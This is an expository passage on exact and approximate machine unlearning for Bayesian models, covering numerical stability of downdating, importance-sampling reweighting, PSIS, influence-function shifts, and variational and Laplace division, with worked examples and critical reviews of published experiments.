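So far we have assumed exact arithmetic. Computers usually store real numbers to about 16 significant digits, and subtraction can cancel the correct digits while leaving the rounding errors. A few deletions from a large dataset rarely cause significant error. The risk grows with long sequences of deletions, and it is greatest when a deleted observation provided most of the model's information about some direction in input space.

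*Leverage* measures how much an observation supplied. For an observation with inputs x, it is

h = xᵀVx / σ²

where V is the covariance matrix of the full posterior. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it is the share of the model's precision about its prediction at x that came from this one observation. The denominator in the rank-one formulas is σ²(1 − h), so as leverage approaches 1, we divide by a number close to zero.

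Suppose a regression has one input variable, with values 1, 2 and 10, and both the prior precision and the noise variance are 1. The total precision is 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 106, so the last observation has leverage h = 100/106 = 0.943. Deleting it leaves a precision of 6 and multiplies any relative error in the stored 106 by 1/(1 − h) = 106/6, or about 17.7.

With a more extreme input, the result has no correct digits. If someone enters the 10 in the wrong units, as 10⁹, it contributes 10¹⁸ to the precision. The computer adds the remaining 6 and rounds the total back to 10¹⁸, so deleting the observation later leaves a precision of 0 instead of 6. The 6 was lost when the faulty observation was added, although the error becomes visible only after the deletion. Stewart (1994), in *On the Stability of Sequential Updates and Downdates*, makes the same point with ten-digit arithmetic and notes that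 people sometimes blame the deletion for such losses.

### Stable downdating and refitting

Numerical analysts call the removal of an observation *downdating*. To limit rounding error, they usually work with the Cholesky factor of Λ, a triangular matrix R for which RᵀR = Λ. *Efficient EM Training of Gaussian Mixtures with Missing Data* (2012) notes that calculations with this factor are as fast as those with the explicit inverse and numerically more stable.

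An earlier report, Stewart's *The Effects of Rounding Error on an Algorithm for Downdating a Cholesky Factorization* (1977), analyses one such algorithm. The algorithm first computes the leverage of the row to be removed and stops if it is 1 or more, because no valid precision matrix would be left. Otherwise it applies a series of rotations to R, which do not magnify errors. Stewart proved that the algorithm is very stable, so any serious inaccuracy comes from the problem itself. He also proved that the problem is badly conditioned if the leverage is very close to 1, and that the leverage must be close to 1 if a deletion greatly reduces the precision in any direction.

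The choice of algorithm matters more when additions follow deletions. In a 1994 paper, Stewart tested three algorithms twenty times each by removing a row, which left the matrix nearly singular, and then adding a row that made it well conditioned again. After the removal, all three had relative errors of about 10⁻⁵ to 0.4. After the addition, the errors of two algorithms fell to 5 × 10⁻¹³ or less. The third, based on hyperbolic transformations, still had errors of 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ and failed outright in a few trials.

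Errors from deletion can therefore fade, but they don't always. Stewart's error bound grows with the size of the matrix that would result if every row were added and none deleted. If one row was much larger than the rest, the bound allows a lasting inaccuracy even after that row is deleted. This inaccuracy would be residue, an effect of the deleted observation that remains in the model.

Computing with more digits also reduces the error. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning* combined sums from up to 100 clients and, before any deletion, compared the resulting weights with those from a regression fitted centrally. In single precision (about 7 digits), the relative error in the weights was about 5 × 10⁻³ when solving for them afresh and about 10⁻⁴ when updating the inverse. In double precision, both errors were around 10⁻⁹. The paper also advises anyone who updates the inverse to recompute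 it from the stored sums periodically, and whenever the check on a deletion fails or becomes unreliable.

Recomputing the inverse clears the errors accumulated in it, but not those in the sums. To clear those, the owner has to add up the retained data again, which is impossible if they kept only the sums. Counts don't have this problem, because computers add and subtract whole numbers exactly, up to a very large limit. An owner can get the same benefit for measurements by storing them as whole numbers of a small unit, such as hundredths of a degree.

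### What rules a model out

Many common models have no fixed-size set of sufficient statistics. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and the likelihood of a "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−xᵀθ)). Each input x contributes a factor with a different shape, and these factors do not combine into a fixed number of totals. Linear regression has the same problem if its noise follows a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional large errors. Dividing out the likelihood is still correct in these models, but the resulting posterior has no simple formula.

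Even a finite set of statistics is not enough if an observation can't be subtracted from it. In the earlier example with an unknown maximum and readings of 2, 3 and 9, the model stores only "three readings, largest 9". Deleting the 3 leaves the largest reading at 9, but deleting the 9 requires the second-largest reading, which the model did not store.

Some algorithms use sums, but the results of earlier sums determine which ones they compute next. K-means clustering, for example, assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats. Removing one point can change the first set of averages, and therefore every later assignment. Cao and Yang subtract the point from the final sums and continue iterating until the centres stop moving. For an iteratively trained detector of malicious PDF files, this approach took an average of 2.4 iterations,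 compared with 42 for retraining.

They consider the removal complete if retraining could have produced the same result from some starting point. This is weaker than requiring the results to follow the same distribution as retrained models. Starting from the old centres may favour solutions close to the old one, which a random start would reach less often.

Exact removal can also fail in a conjugate model if earlier choices depended on the data. A noise variance σ² or a prior estimated from all the data causes the same problem as a power w calculated from them. Removal can still be exact if the choice can be redone from sums. For example, Zozzle selects its features using counts, so Cao and Yang update the counts, score the features again and replace any that no longer qualify.

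*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade et al., 2026) avoids the problem by making these choices with a small random part of the data, 0.5% in the main experiments. The system uses this part to train a basic model and a rule for sorting inputs into cells. For each cell, it stores counts and sums of the basic model's errors over all the data, and uses them to correct the model's predictions. Deleting an observation from the other 99.5% changes only the counts and sums, while deleting one from the small part requires rebuilding everything.

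In tests on nine datasets, Tavory and colleagues deleted 100 points and got predictions that matched, to the last bit, those from sums rebuilt without those points. Their proof that this always happens assumes that addition is exact. That is true for counts, but sums of decimals can be rounded, so the tests are better evidence about rounding than the proof is.

The method is less accurate on some tasks. Tavory and colleagues compared it with SISA, which splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and retrains only the model affected by a deletion. On a dataset of online comments, the method's expected deletion time was 0.2 seconds, compared with 109 seconds for SISA, and it lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image, it lost 15.6 points. These figures come from a version that sorts inputs with a rule learned from all of them, so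 it can delete an observation's label exactly but not its input.

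## How is an observation removed when the posterior is only a set of samples?

Logistic regression and other models whose data can't be summarized by a fixed set of totals have no simple formula for the posterior, so statisticians often describe it with random samples, or draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces these draws by proposing moves from one parameter value to another. It accepts or rejects each move by comparing the prior times the likelihood at the two values. After enough moves, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so the values it visits serve as draws from the posterior.

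To delete an observation, we can keep the draws and change how much each one counts:

weight of θ = 1 / p(deleted | θ)

Suppose we have 1,000 draws from the coin's posterior after heads, heads, tails, of which 494 are the fair coin and 506 the biased one. To delete the tail, we give each fair draw a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each biased draw a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The biased coin's share of the total weight is 2,530 / 3,518 = 0.719, the same answer as before. This technique, importance sampling, requires the draws and the deleted data but not the retained data.

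The weighted draws shouldn't be kept. Anyone who ignores the weights recovers the full posterior, and in a model of a normal mean with known noise, someone can calculate the deleted reading from just two draws and their weights. The owner can avoid this by resampling the draws in proportion to their weights, then destroying the original draws and the weights.

### When the weights become unreliable

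In the earlier normal-mean example, the posterior given the observations 2, 3 and 10 had mean 3.75 and standard deviation 0.5. Without the 10, the mean is 1.667 and the standard deviation 0.577. Half of the retained-data posterior therefore lies below 1.667, but only about 15 in a million draws from the full posterior fall there. The lowest of 10,000 draws is typically about 1.8, so a weighted average of them will typically be above the correct mean of 1.667, whatever the weights.

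Few draws have a low mean, because the reading of 10 shifted the posterior away from low values. A reading of 10 is very improbable when the mean is low, so any draw there gets an enormous weight, and a handful of draws can determine the whole result.

A common measure of how many useful draws remain is the number of draws divided by the average squared weight, with the weights scaled to average one. If we delete the 3, the average squared weight is 1.54, so 10,000 draws leave about 6,500 useful ones. If we delete the 10, the average squared weight is about 2 × 10¹¹.

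In some cases this average is infinite. Suppose the posterior for a mean μ is normal with mean m and variance s², and the noise in the deleted observation y has variance σ². The weight is proportional to exp((y − μ)² / (2σ²)), so the average squared weight is proportional to

∫ exp( (y − μ)²/σ² − (μ − m)²/(2s²) ) dμ

For large μ, the exponent behaves like μ² × (1/σ² − 1/(2s²)). The integral is finite only if the bracket is negative, which means s² < σ²/2. If the bracket is zero, the exponent is linear in μ and the integral is still infinite. In this model, s²/σ² is the leverage, the share of the posterior's precision that comes from the observation. The weights therefore have infinite variance when the leverage is one half or more.

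In the example, s² is 1/4 and σ² is 1, so the bracket is 1 − 2 = −1 and the weights have finite variance. If the 3 had come from a better instrument, with a noise variance of 0.2, it would contribute a precision of 5. The prior and the other two readings contribute a total of 3, so its leverage would be 5/8. The bracket would then be 5 − 4 = +1, and deleting the 3 would give weights with infinite variance.

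Division is still valid at that leverage, because Montcho and colleagues require only that the quotients have a finite total, which holds in this model for any leverage below one. The weighted estimates eventually converge on the right answer, but we can't rely on them after any realistic number of draws. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) reports simulations with infinite-variance weights in which plain estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws. The sample variance of the weights doesn't clearly reveal the problem, because it is finite for any finite number of draws.

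### Outliers and groups

The 10 has a leverage of only 1/4, so its deletion shows that low leverage is not enough. If the noise variance is also unknown, an outlier can make the variance of the weights infinite. Mario Peruggia showed in 1997 that, in Bayesian linear regression, the weights have finite variance only if the leverage is small, the sample is large enough and the residual (the gap between the observation and the fitted value) is small enough. *Case-deletion importance sampling estimators* (Epifani, MacEachern and Peruggia, 2008) extends this result to groups of observations and to other models, including logistic regression.

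With a standard noninformative prior, their residual condition for a single deletion simplifies to

(residual)² / (sum of all squared residuals) < 1/2 − h

Here h is the leverage from an ordinary least-squares fit, which leaves out the prior. If we estimate a mean from 20 readings, each has a leverage of 1/20. Deleting a reading gives the importance weights infinite variance if its squared residual is more than 45% of the residual sum of squares. Such an outlier makes small noise variances very improbable under the full posterior, so few draws fall there, although the other 19 readings may favour those values.

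Deletions that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. In the same model, a group of r readings out of n has a leverage of r/n by the measure Epifani and colleagues use, so deleting more than half of the readings always gives infinite variance. The owner can check these conditions before reweighting the samples. If the conditions fail, Epifani and colleagues advise a more sophisticated form of importance sampling or refitting the model.

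### Smoothing the largest weights

Most models have no such formulas, so statisticians look at the weights themselves. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), the method of Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, works as follows for S draws:

1. Take the largest weights, either a fifth of them or 3√S, whichever is fewer. With 4,000 draws, this is about 190.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to these weights.
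3. Replace them with the values that the fitted distribution would lead one to expect for the largest weight, the second largest and so on.
4. Reduce any new weight that exceeds the largest original one.

The fit also estimates k, which describes how heavy the tail is. Moments of the weights are finite only up to about order 1/k, so the variance is infinite once k reaches 1/2 and the mean no longer exists once k reaches 1. Vehtari and colleagues found that PSIS still gives useful results for estimates of k up to about 0.7, and recommend that software warn the user when the estimate is higher. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the final version under the same title.

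In the normal-mean model, the weights have finite moments up to order 1/h, so the theoretical k equals the leverage h, which is 0.25 for both the 3 and the 10. But the estimate from 4,000 draws would be around 0.3 for the 3 and around 1.3 for the 10, because it describes the part of the tail that the draws can reach. This makes the estimate more useful than the theoretical value for deciding whether to trust a particular set of draws.

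Smoothing the weights makes the results more stable but adds some bias. This is usually a good trade in cross-validation, but the bias is a problem in deletion because it tends to move the result back towards the posterior that includes the deleted data. Equal weights would leave that posterior unchanged, and shrinking the largest weights brings them closer to equal. Smoothing also cannot add draws where there are none.

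Several recent methods try to improve on plain importance sampling and PSIS. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) compares one of them with both on a model with one held-out observation, and reports particularly large improvements for log predictive densities and interval scores. These results are encouraging, but the test is limited because it uses only a single observation, with the value 2.

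*Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) compares PSIS with moment matching for removing whole groups of observations. Moment matching shifts and rescales the draws to match their weighted mean and variance, then weights them again. PSIS took on the order of 10⁴ evaluations of the log density, moment matching 10⁶ to 10⁷, and refitting 10⁷ to 10⁸.

*Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process* (2026) deals with models of points on a map, where deleting a whole region makes the weights highly variable. The method reweights only the model's few hyperparameters, such as those that control how smoothly the density of points varies, and approximates the rest of the retained-data posterior directly. This avoids most of the variability in the weights because the data in a deleted region are usually much less informative about the hyperparameters than about the density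 of points in that region.

### Shifting every draw

*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* takes a different approach. It leaves the weights equal and moves every draw by the same amount, which it calculates from an *MCMC influence function*:

I = −[average curvature of log p(θ, all data)]⁻¹ × [average gradient of log p(deleted | θ)]

new draw = old draw − I

The averages are over the posterior draws. The gradient gives the direction in which the deleted data move the parameters, and the curvature determines how far they can move them, given the prior and all the data. In a large model the curvature is a very large matrix, so the method uses repeated multiplications to approximate the product of its inverse and the gradient.

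For the observations 2, 3 and 10, the curvature is −4 and the average gradient for the 10 is 10 − 3.75 = 6.25, so I is 1.56. Subtracting it moves the posterior mean from 3.75 to 2.19, three quarters of the way to the correct value of 1.667. In this model the method always moves the mean a fraction 1 − h of the correct distance, because it uses the curvature from before the deletion. The standard deviation stays at 0.5, but it should rise to 0.577. The KL divergence from the retained-data posterior falls from 6.5 to 0.43, while the best possible shift would reduce it to 0.02.

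The paper proves that the error in the shift shrinks with the square of the deleted fraction. The proof's assumptions include local strong convexity, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network. As the paper notes, a shift can't change the shape of the distribution, so it can't recover the retained-data posterior exactly.

In one experiment, deleting 800 of 2,000 points from a mixture model with four clusters gave a result that looked close to retraining. A harder test used small Bayesian neural networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, and deleted 3,000 or all 5,000 training images of one class in batches of 64. The table gives the results for one of the two samplers, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to ordinary training steps. The attack guesses from the network's confidence whether an image was in the training data.

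| | Error on deleted images (3,000 / 5,000 deleted) | Deleted images that the attack labels as training data (3,000 / 5,000 deleted) |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 18.9% / 19.1% | 80% / 81% |
| 1,000 more MCMC steps per request | 28.7% / 54.1% | 72% / 46% |
| Influence function | 31.1% / 74.0% | 69% / 27% |
| Retraining | 46.7% / 100% | 52% / 0% |

The influence function came closer to retraining than the extra MCMC steps did, and was faster. But with 3,000 images deleted, it closed less than half of the gap in error. It did better on Fashion-MNIST, a simpler dataset of clothing images, where deleting a whole class raised the error on that class from 17% to 98%.

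*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* defines removal by a limit on the KL divergence from retraining. For the 3,000 images, it reports an estimated divergence of about 4.08 million without deletion and 4.07 million after it, so hardly anything changed by that definition. The estimate may be too crude to detect an improvement, because it used only 100 draws of a whole network's weights from each distribution, but either way it doesn't support a claim of removal.

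The paper's "importance sampling" baseline, despite its name, continues the MCMC chain for extra steps on the retained data and doesn't reweight any draws. The experiments therefore don't compare the influence function with reweighting.

### Sampling more widely in advance

If the trouble is that the draws miss part of the target, one solution is to spread them out before anyone asks for a deletion. Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, do this with a method called MCU. They raise the prior times the likelihood to a power α below one, which flattens the distribution, and run MCMC on the result. For each draw, they store

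H(θ) = log p(all data | θ) + log p(θ)

When a deletion request arrives, each draw gets the weight

exp((1 − α) × H(θ)) / p(deleted | θ)

The exponential undoes the flattening, and the division removes the data. The owner can then use the weighted draws as the new posterior, or get a single set of parameters by taking their average or the most probable draw. None of these steps requires the retained data.

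For a normal posterior, flattening multiplies the variance by 1/α and moves the leverage threshold from 1/2 to 1 − α/2, which is 0.95 when α = 0.1. If we delete the 10 from the example, 10,000 flattened draws have an effective sample size of about 2,000, whereas the same number of ordinary draws was practically useless.

This advantage disappears quickly as the number of parameters grows, because most of the flattened draws land where both posteriors have low density. If the posterior is roughly normal, flattening with α = 0.1 divides the effective sample size by about 2.3 for every parameter, even before an observation is removed. With nine parameters, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about six.

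Nguyen and colleagues tested MCU on logistic regression and compared it with an earlier version of the influence-function method, which uses the retained data. In one test, a model with nine parameters predicted diabetes from the medical records of 590 patients, and 200 of them withdrew their data. The test used 23 groups of 200, chosen because removing them would change the model. With 10,000 draws and α = 0.1, MCU matched the accuracy of retraining more closely than the influence function did, and took much less time. Matching accuracy is a weaker requirement than matching a distribution, which may be why so few effective draws were enough.

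The other main test used 100,000 web pages, some of them phishing pages. Nguyen and colleagues gave 200 similar pages the wrong labels, trained a model and then deleted those pages, repeating this for 20 sets. With five features per page, the two methods performed about equally well. With 52 features, the influence function came closer to retraining, as expected if flattening wastes more draws in higher dimensions. They also used MCU to look for bad data. Deleting the mislabelled pages raised accuracy, while deleting random sets of correctly labelled pages lowered it.

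Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, spread the draws more selectively. Their chain samples from a mixture of all the posteriors that would result from deleting one observation. The weight for deleting observation i is

(1 / p(y_i | θ)) / (sum of 1 / p(y_j | θ) over all observations j)

This weight always lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is finite however influential the observation is. The method takes about as much computation as fitting the model once. The guarantee holds for removing any one observation, which is what cross-validation needs, but an organisation that receives a second erasure request would have to run a new chain.

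The theorem about exact deletion in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* specifies the distribution that should result from a deletion, but someone who has only samples from the old distribution must still reweight them or run a sampler.

### Running the chain again

If the retained data are still available, the simplest method is often to start new MCMC chains from the old draws, leaving the deleted observation out of the likelihood. Most of the old draws are still plausible after a small deletion, so the chains usually settle faster than they would from random starting points. The result doesn't depend on a few large weights, and the usual MCMC checks apply.

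A chain can also recover parameter values that a zero likelihood ruled out, which reweighting can't do. In the earlier example with an unknown maximum, a chain can move down to any value above 3 once the reading of 9 has been removed.

The main risk is stopping too soon, since a chain that has barely moved still reflects the deleted data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 1,000 steps after each request left the error on the deleted class at 54%, when it should have been 100%. Comparing the continued chains with a few started from other points helps reveal whether they have run long enough, especially if the posterior has several peaks. For some noisy-gradient samplers, researchers have proved how many steps are enough.

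Reweighting makes most sense when the retained data are no longer available, or when cross-validation requires thousands of separate deletions and the estimates of k are low. For a permanent deletion, rerunning the chain is safer if k exceeds 0.7, the deleted group is large, or the model has many parameters. *Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for astrophysical model comparison using gravitational-wave background data* (2026) gives the same threshold for preferring an exact refit, but its own analysis doesn't need the threshold because it refits the model for each data point left out.

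## How is the division approximated with variational and Laplace posteriors, and when does it fail?

A posterior that has no formula can be stored as random draws, or it can be approximated by a simple distribution, usually a normal one, with only the mean and covariance kept. To delete an observation, we divide this approximation by the observation's likelihood. Because the likelihood is exact and the approximation is not, the division can remove more than the observation added.

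There are two common ways to choose the simple distribution. The *Laplace approximation* is a normal distribution centred on the most probable θ, with a precision that matches the curvature of the log posterior there. *Variational inference* searches a family of simple distributions for the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. The winner is the *variational posterior*. Since we can't compute the divergence itself, the search maximises

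E_q[log p(data | θ)] − KL( q ‖ prior )

which leads to the same q. Statisticians call p(data) the evidence, and this quantity the evidence lower bound because it never exceeds log p(data). Its average log-likelihood favours parameter values that fit the data, and its KL divergence keeps q near the prior.

### The evidence upper bound

Nguyen and colleagues, in their 2020 work on variational unlearning, derive a counterpart for deletion. If we take logarithms in the division formula, add and subtract log q(θ), average over q and rearrange, we get the *evidence upper bound*:

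U(q) = E_q[log p(deleted | θ)] + KL( q ‖ p(θ | all) ) = log p(deleted | retained) + KL( q ‖ p(θ | retained) )

The right-hand expression contains a constant and the divergence from the retained-data posterior, so minimising U brings q as close as possible to that posterior. The deletion loss of Montcho and colleagues is U minus the constant. We can compute the middle expression without the retained data. Its average log-likelihood term moves q towards parameter values that make the deleted data improbable, and its KL term keeps q near the old posterior.

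For the coin that landed heads, heads, tails, we can compute U exactly for three ways of deleting the tail:

| Belief after deletion | Average log-likelihood of the tail | KL from the full posterior | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −1.157 | 0 | −1.157 |
| Retained-data posterior | −1.352 | 0.094 | −1.258 |
| Certain that the coin is biased | −1.609 | 0.681 | −0.928 |

The minimum of U, −1.258, is the logarithm of 0.284, the probability of a tail after two heads. A posterior that puts all its probability on the biased coin makes the tail as improbable as this model allows, but its U is worse than that of the unchanged posterior. Nguyen and colleagues call deletion *catastrophic unlearning* when it leaves a model performing much worse than retraining would. In principle, the KL divergence prevents this.

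Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the divergence between two models' predictions is never larger than the divergence between their distributions over parameters, so a small enough gap in U also guarantees good predictions. *A Unified PAC Bayesian Framework for Machine Unlearning via Information Risk Minimization* reaches the same objective from learning theory. It shows that minimising U also optimises a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of guarantee on a model's average error on new data.

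All of this assumes that the old posterior in the formula is exact. If we had an exact posterior, we would seldom need a variational one, so in practice Nguyen and colleagues substitute the variational posterior. The guarantee then concerns the distance to the variational posterior divided by the removed observation's likelihood (and normalized), rather than the distance to the exact posterior given the remaining data.

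### A normal approximation with the wrong tail

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and the probability of a "yes" answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The prior on θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. After eight yes answers, the most probable θ is 2.48, and the Laplace approximation has a variance of 1.22.

If we delete all eight answers, we should get back the prior, under which "yes" has a probability of 50%. Dividing their likelihood out of the Laplace approximation instead gives a distribution close to a normal with mean −7.25. This puts the probability of "yes" at about 0.1%, as we might expect after a long run of "no" answers.

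The eight answers have a likelihood of about e⁻⁵⁸ at θ = −7.25, so dividing it out multiplies the density there by e⁵⁸. The exact posterior is small enough there to cancel this factor. The normal approximation matches the exact posterior near θ = 2.48, but at θ = −7.25 it is roughly 36 billion times too high. This error had no practical effect on predictions before the deletion.

The quotient is at least a valid distribution, because the log of this likelihood is roughly linear in the tail and the log of a normal density eventually falls faster. With normal noise, the log-likelihood falls quadratically, as does the log of the normal approximation, so the quotient may not be a valid distribution.

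### A division that leaves no distribution

Take a linear regression with two weights, a normal prior with mean 0 and precision 1 for each, and noise with variance 1. Three observations all have the inputs (1, 1), so each adds a matrix of ones to the precision:

exact precision = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + 3 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[4, 3], [3, 4]]

Many variational methods make the *mean-field* assumption, which treats the parameters as independent. The best mean-field posterior keeps only the diagonal, leaving [[4, 0], [0, 4]]. We learned mainly about the sum of the two weights from the observations, but this approximation doesn't capture that.

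Dividing out all three likelihoods still subtracts the full matrices:

[[4, 0], [0, 4]] − 3 × [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[1, −3], [−3, 1]]

The precision matrix has eigenvalues 4 and −2. Because one eigenvalue is negative, the density grows without limit as the two weights increase together, so it cannot be normalized. Exact division would have returned the prior.

A program that minimises U may not detect that U has no minimum. With outcomes of 2, 2 and 10, both weights have a posterior mean of 2, and removing all three observations should return the means to 0. If both means equal s, U is −2s² + 12s plus a constant. An optimiser that starts at s = 2 moves downhill, passes the correct answer at 0 and continues towards minus infinity, so the mean it reports depends on when it stops.

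The division can fail after only a few deletions. With n observations whose d inputs all equal 1, the mean-field precision of each weight is n + 1, and deleting r observations leaves a precision of n + 1 − rd in the direction where all the weights increase together. For 50 weights and 1,000 observations, this precision becomes negative at the twenty-first deletion. This is an extreme case, because real inputs vary and a mean-field posterior is exact if the inputs are uncorrelated. But the owner of a linear model can and should check the eigenvalues before deleting anything.

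### Limiting where the division applies

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the main problems occur where the variational posterior q has low density. One reason is that minimising KL(q ‖ posterior) penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has little, but hardly at all for missing places where the posterior has some, so q is often too narrow. The other is that the optimiser relies on random draws from q, few of which land in the tails.

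Their first remedy is an *adjusted likelihood*, which equals p(deleted | θ) where the old variational posterior exceeds a fraction λ of its maximum, and 1 everywhere else. Since dividing by 1 changes nothing, deletion happens only where that posterior is high. Setting λ to 0 gives the plain division, and setting it to 1 gives no deletion.

The choice of λ can determine the answer. In the yes/no example, the density after plain division rises steadily as the parameter decreases from 2.48 to −7.25. With an adjusted likelihood, the density therefore peaks where the division stops. The peak is at about −1.6 with λ = 0.001 and about −4.6 with λ = 10⁻⁹, neither of which is close to 0.

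The other remedy reverses the KL divergence, minimising KL(target ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ target), where the target is the old variational posterior divided by the likelihood. This is the same as choosing the q that maximises

average of [ log q(θ) / p(deleted | θ) ] over draws θ from the old variational posterior

Each draw has the weight 1 / p(deleted | θ), as in importance sampling. If q can be any normal distribution, the one that minimizes reverse KL has the weighted mean and covariance of the draws. Minimizing reverse KL therefore turns the reweighted draws back into a compact formula, but the result depends on the same unreliable weights.

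The draws also limit how far deletion can move the fitted posterior. In the yes/no example, 10,000 draws from the Laplace approximation typically reach no lower than about −1.8, so the fitted mean can't end up at −7.25. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since it restrains deletion in the tails without any λ. This helps keep deletion from ruining the model, but it doesn't ensure that the deleted data's influence is removed. If the retained-data posterior does lie in the tail, the same limit keeps reverse KL from reaching it.

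Neither remedy corrects the error caused by a missing correlation. If we delete only the outcome of 10 from the two-weight regression, the division now gives a valid distribution with both means at −1. Minimising the KL divergence exactly, in either direction, leaves them there, whereas retraining gives 0.8.

### What the 2020 tests showed

The plain bound, with λ at 0, failed in most of the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. One test used a Gaussian process to separate yellow from blue points in the two-moons dataset, a standard artificial problem. The model summarised the function by its values at 20 inputs to keep the computation manageable. After the researchers deleted mostly yellow points, minimising the plain bound gave blue a high probability where those points had been, and the resulting predictions were much further from the retrained model's than the original model's were. This looks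 like the yes/no failure. The bound worked reasonably well with λ = 10⁻⁹, and reverse KL worked well with no adjustment. Neither did very well when the researchers deleted all 50 yellow points.

The approximation can fail suddenly, as it did in a cubic regression where the variational posterior treated the four coefficients as independent and the deleted points were close together. Without any deletion, the KL divergence from the retrained variational posterior was 0.117. Using the bound with λ = 0.1 reduced the divergence to 0.090, but using it with λ = 0 raised the divergence to 267. Using reverse KL with λ = 0 reduced it to 0.016.

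The plain bound can work if the likelihood changes slowly enough. In one example, the exact full posterior was an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, and the retained-data posterior was the component with mean 0. Starting from a single normal fitted to the mixture, the bound gave a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 1.000, and reverse KL gave 0.062 and 1.018. This is a fairly easy test because the two normals are so close together that their mixture has only one peak, although Nguyen and colleagues present it as having two.

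In two other tests, the original model was already close to the retrained one. For logistic regression on 1,372 banknotes, the researchers deleted 412 at random, and the average divergence between the two models' predictions was only about 0.001. With normal variational posteriors, reverse KL did about as well as leaving the original model unchanged, and the bound did much worse for small λ. Both succeeded when the researchers replaced the normal distributions with a normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a more complicated one.

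The Fashion-MNIST test deleted 10,000 of the 60,000 training images of clothing at random. Only the 650 weights in the network's last layer had a distribution. The other weights stayed fixed during both deletion and retraining, so the features still came from a network trained on the deleted images. Comparing deletion with retraining therefore could not detect the influence those images still had on the features.

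On 10,000 test images, the predictions after reverse-KL deletion matched the retrained model's on 9,934 images (99.34%) and the original model's on 9,922 (99.22%). All three models agreed on those 9,922 images, so the original model would also have scored at least 99.22% against retraining. Deletion changed the other 78 predictions, of which 12 matched the retrained model and 66 matched neither model. If the original model matched the retrained one on more than 12 of those 66 images, it would have scored higher than the model after deletion.

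With λ at 10⁻⁹ or above, neither method noticeably changed the Fashion-MNIST model, possibly because of the number of weights. A typical draw from a normal distribution over 650 weights has a density around 10⁻¹⁴¹ times the maximum, so a threshold of 10⁻⁹ would exclude practically every draw from the division. A value of λ that works for one model may therefore have no effect in a larger one.

The largest test deleted 100,000 of about two million flights from a Gaussian process that summarised its function at 50 inputs. Without deletion, the KL divergence from the retrained variational posterior was 4,344. The two methods gave the following:

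| λ | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻²⁰ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence upper bound | 2,194 | 1,943 | 1,385 | 2,630 |
| Reverse KL | 418 | 367 | 543 | 455 |

Reverse KL removed about 90% of the divergence, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method is useful at scale. But the remaining divergence of 367 is large. If it came entirely from shifted means, it would correspond to a shift of nearly four standard deviations in each of 50 independent directions. Every result in the table would fail a test for approximate removal with a small ε.

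Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL stays usable after highly informative data are removed because it remains close to the old posterior, and that it therefore deletes the data less completely. To stop errors accumulating over several requests, they suggest returning to the original variational posterior each time and deleting all the data requested so far together. The owner would then have to keep both the data people had asked to have deleted and a posterior that still includes their influence.

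### Laplace approximations and neural networks

Rawat and colleagues tested the division on a small but harder problem, in which the deleted data mattered. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on 300 noisy readings from a sine wave, then deleted the middle 200, leaving a cluster of 50 at each end. A network retrained on those clusters would be much less certain than the original in the gap between them.

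Their Laplace method finds the new mean by maximising

log q(θ | all) − log p(deleted | θ)

where q(θ | all) is the old Laplace approximation. It then subtracts the precision that the deleted data contribute, measured at the new mean. A setting λ controls how strongly the result stays near the old posterior. This λ is a weight on the first term and not the density threshold of Nguyen and colleagues.

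In the yes/no example, the eight answers contributed 0.57 to the precision of 0.82 at the old mean, so removing them should leave the prior's precision of 0.25. At the new mean of −7.25, however, the log-likelihood is almost a straight line, so the method subtracts only 0.006. It gets the mean badly wrong and reports more confidence in it than the prior would justify.

In the sine-wave test, a lower λ slightly changed the Laplace method's predictions in the gap and widened its uncertainty there, as it should have. The variational method's predictions changed more but stayed overconfident, and with a small threshold its curve missed one of the retained clusters. Rawat and colleagues concluded that both methods are highly sensitive to their settings. This is a serious practical problem because the obvious way to choose a setting is to compare the result with retraining, which requires the retained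 data that the methods' intended users no longer have.

They also construct a case with one parameter in which the Laplace division does not produce a valid distribution. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations contribute the factors exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). The full posterior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²), which peaks at 0. The θ⁴ term has no curvature at 0, so the Laplace approximation is proportional to exp(−0.5θ²). Dividing out either observation changes the quadratic term in the exponent from −0.5θ² to +0.5θ², so the resulting function goes to infinity in both directions and cannot be normalized. The exact retained-data posterior can be normalized because it still has the −θ⁴ term.

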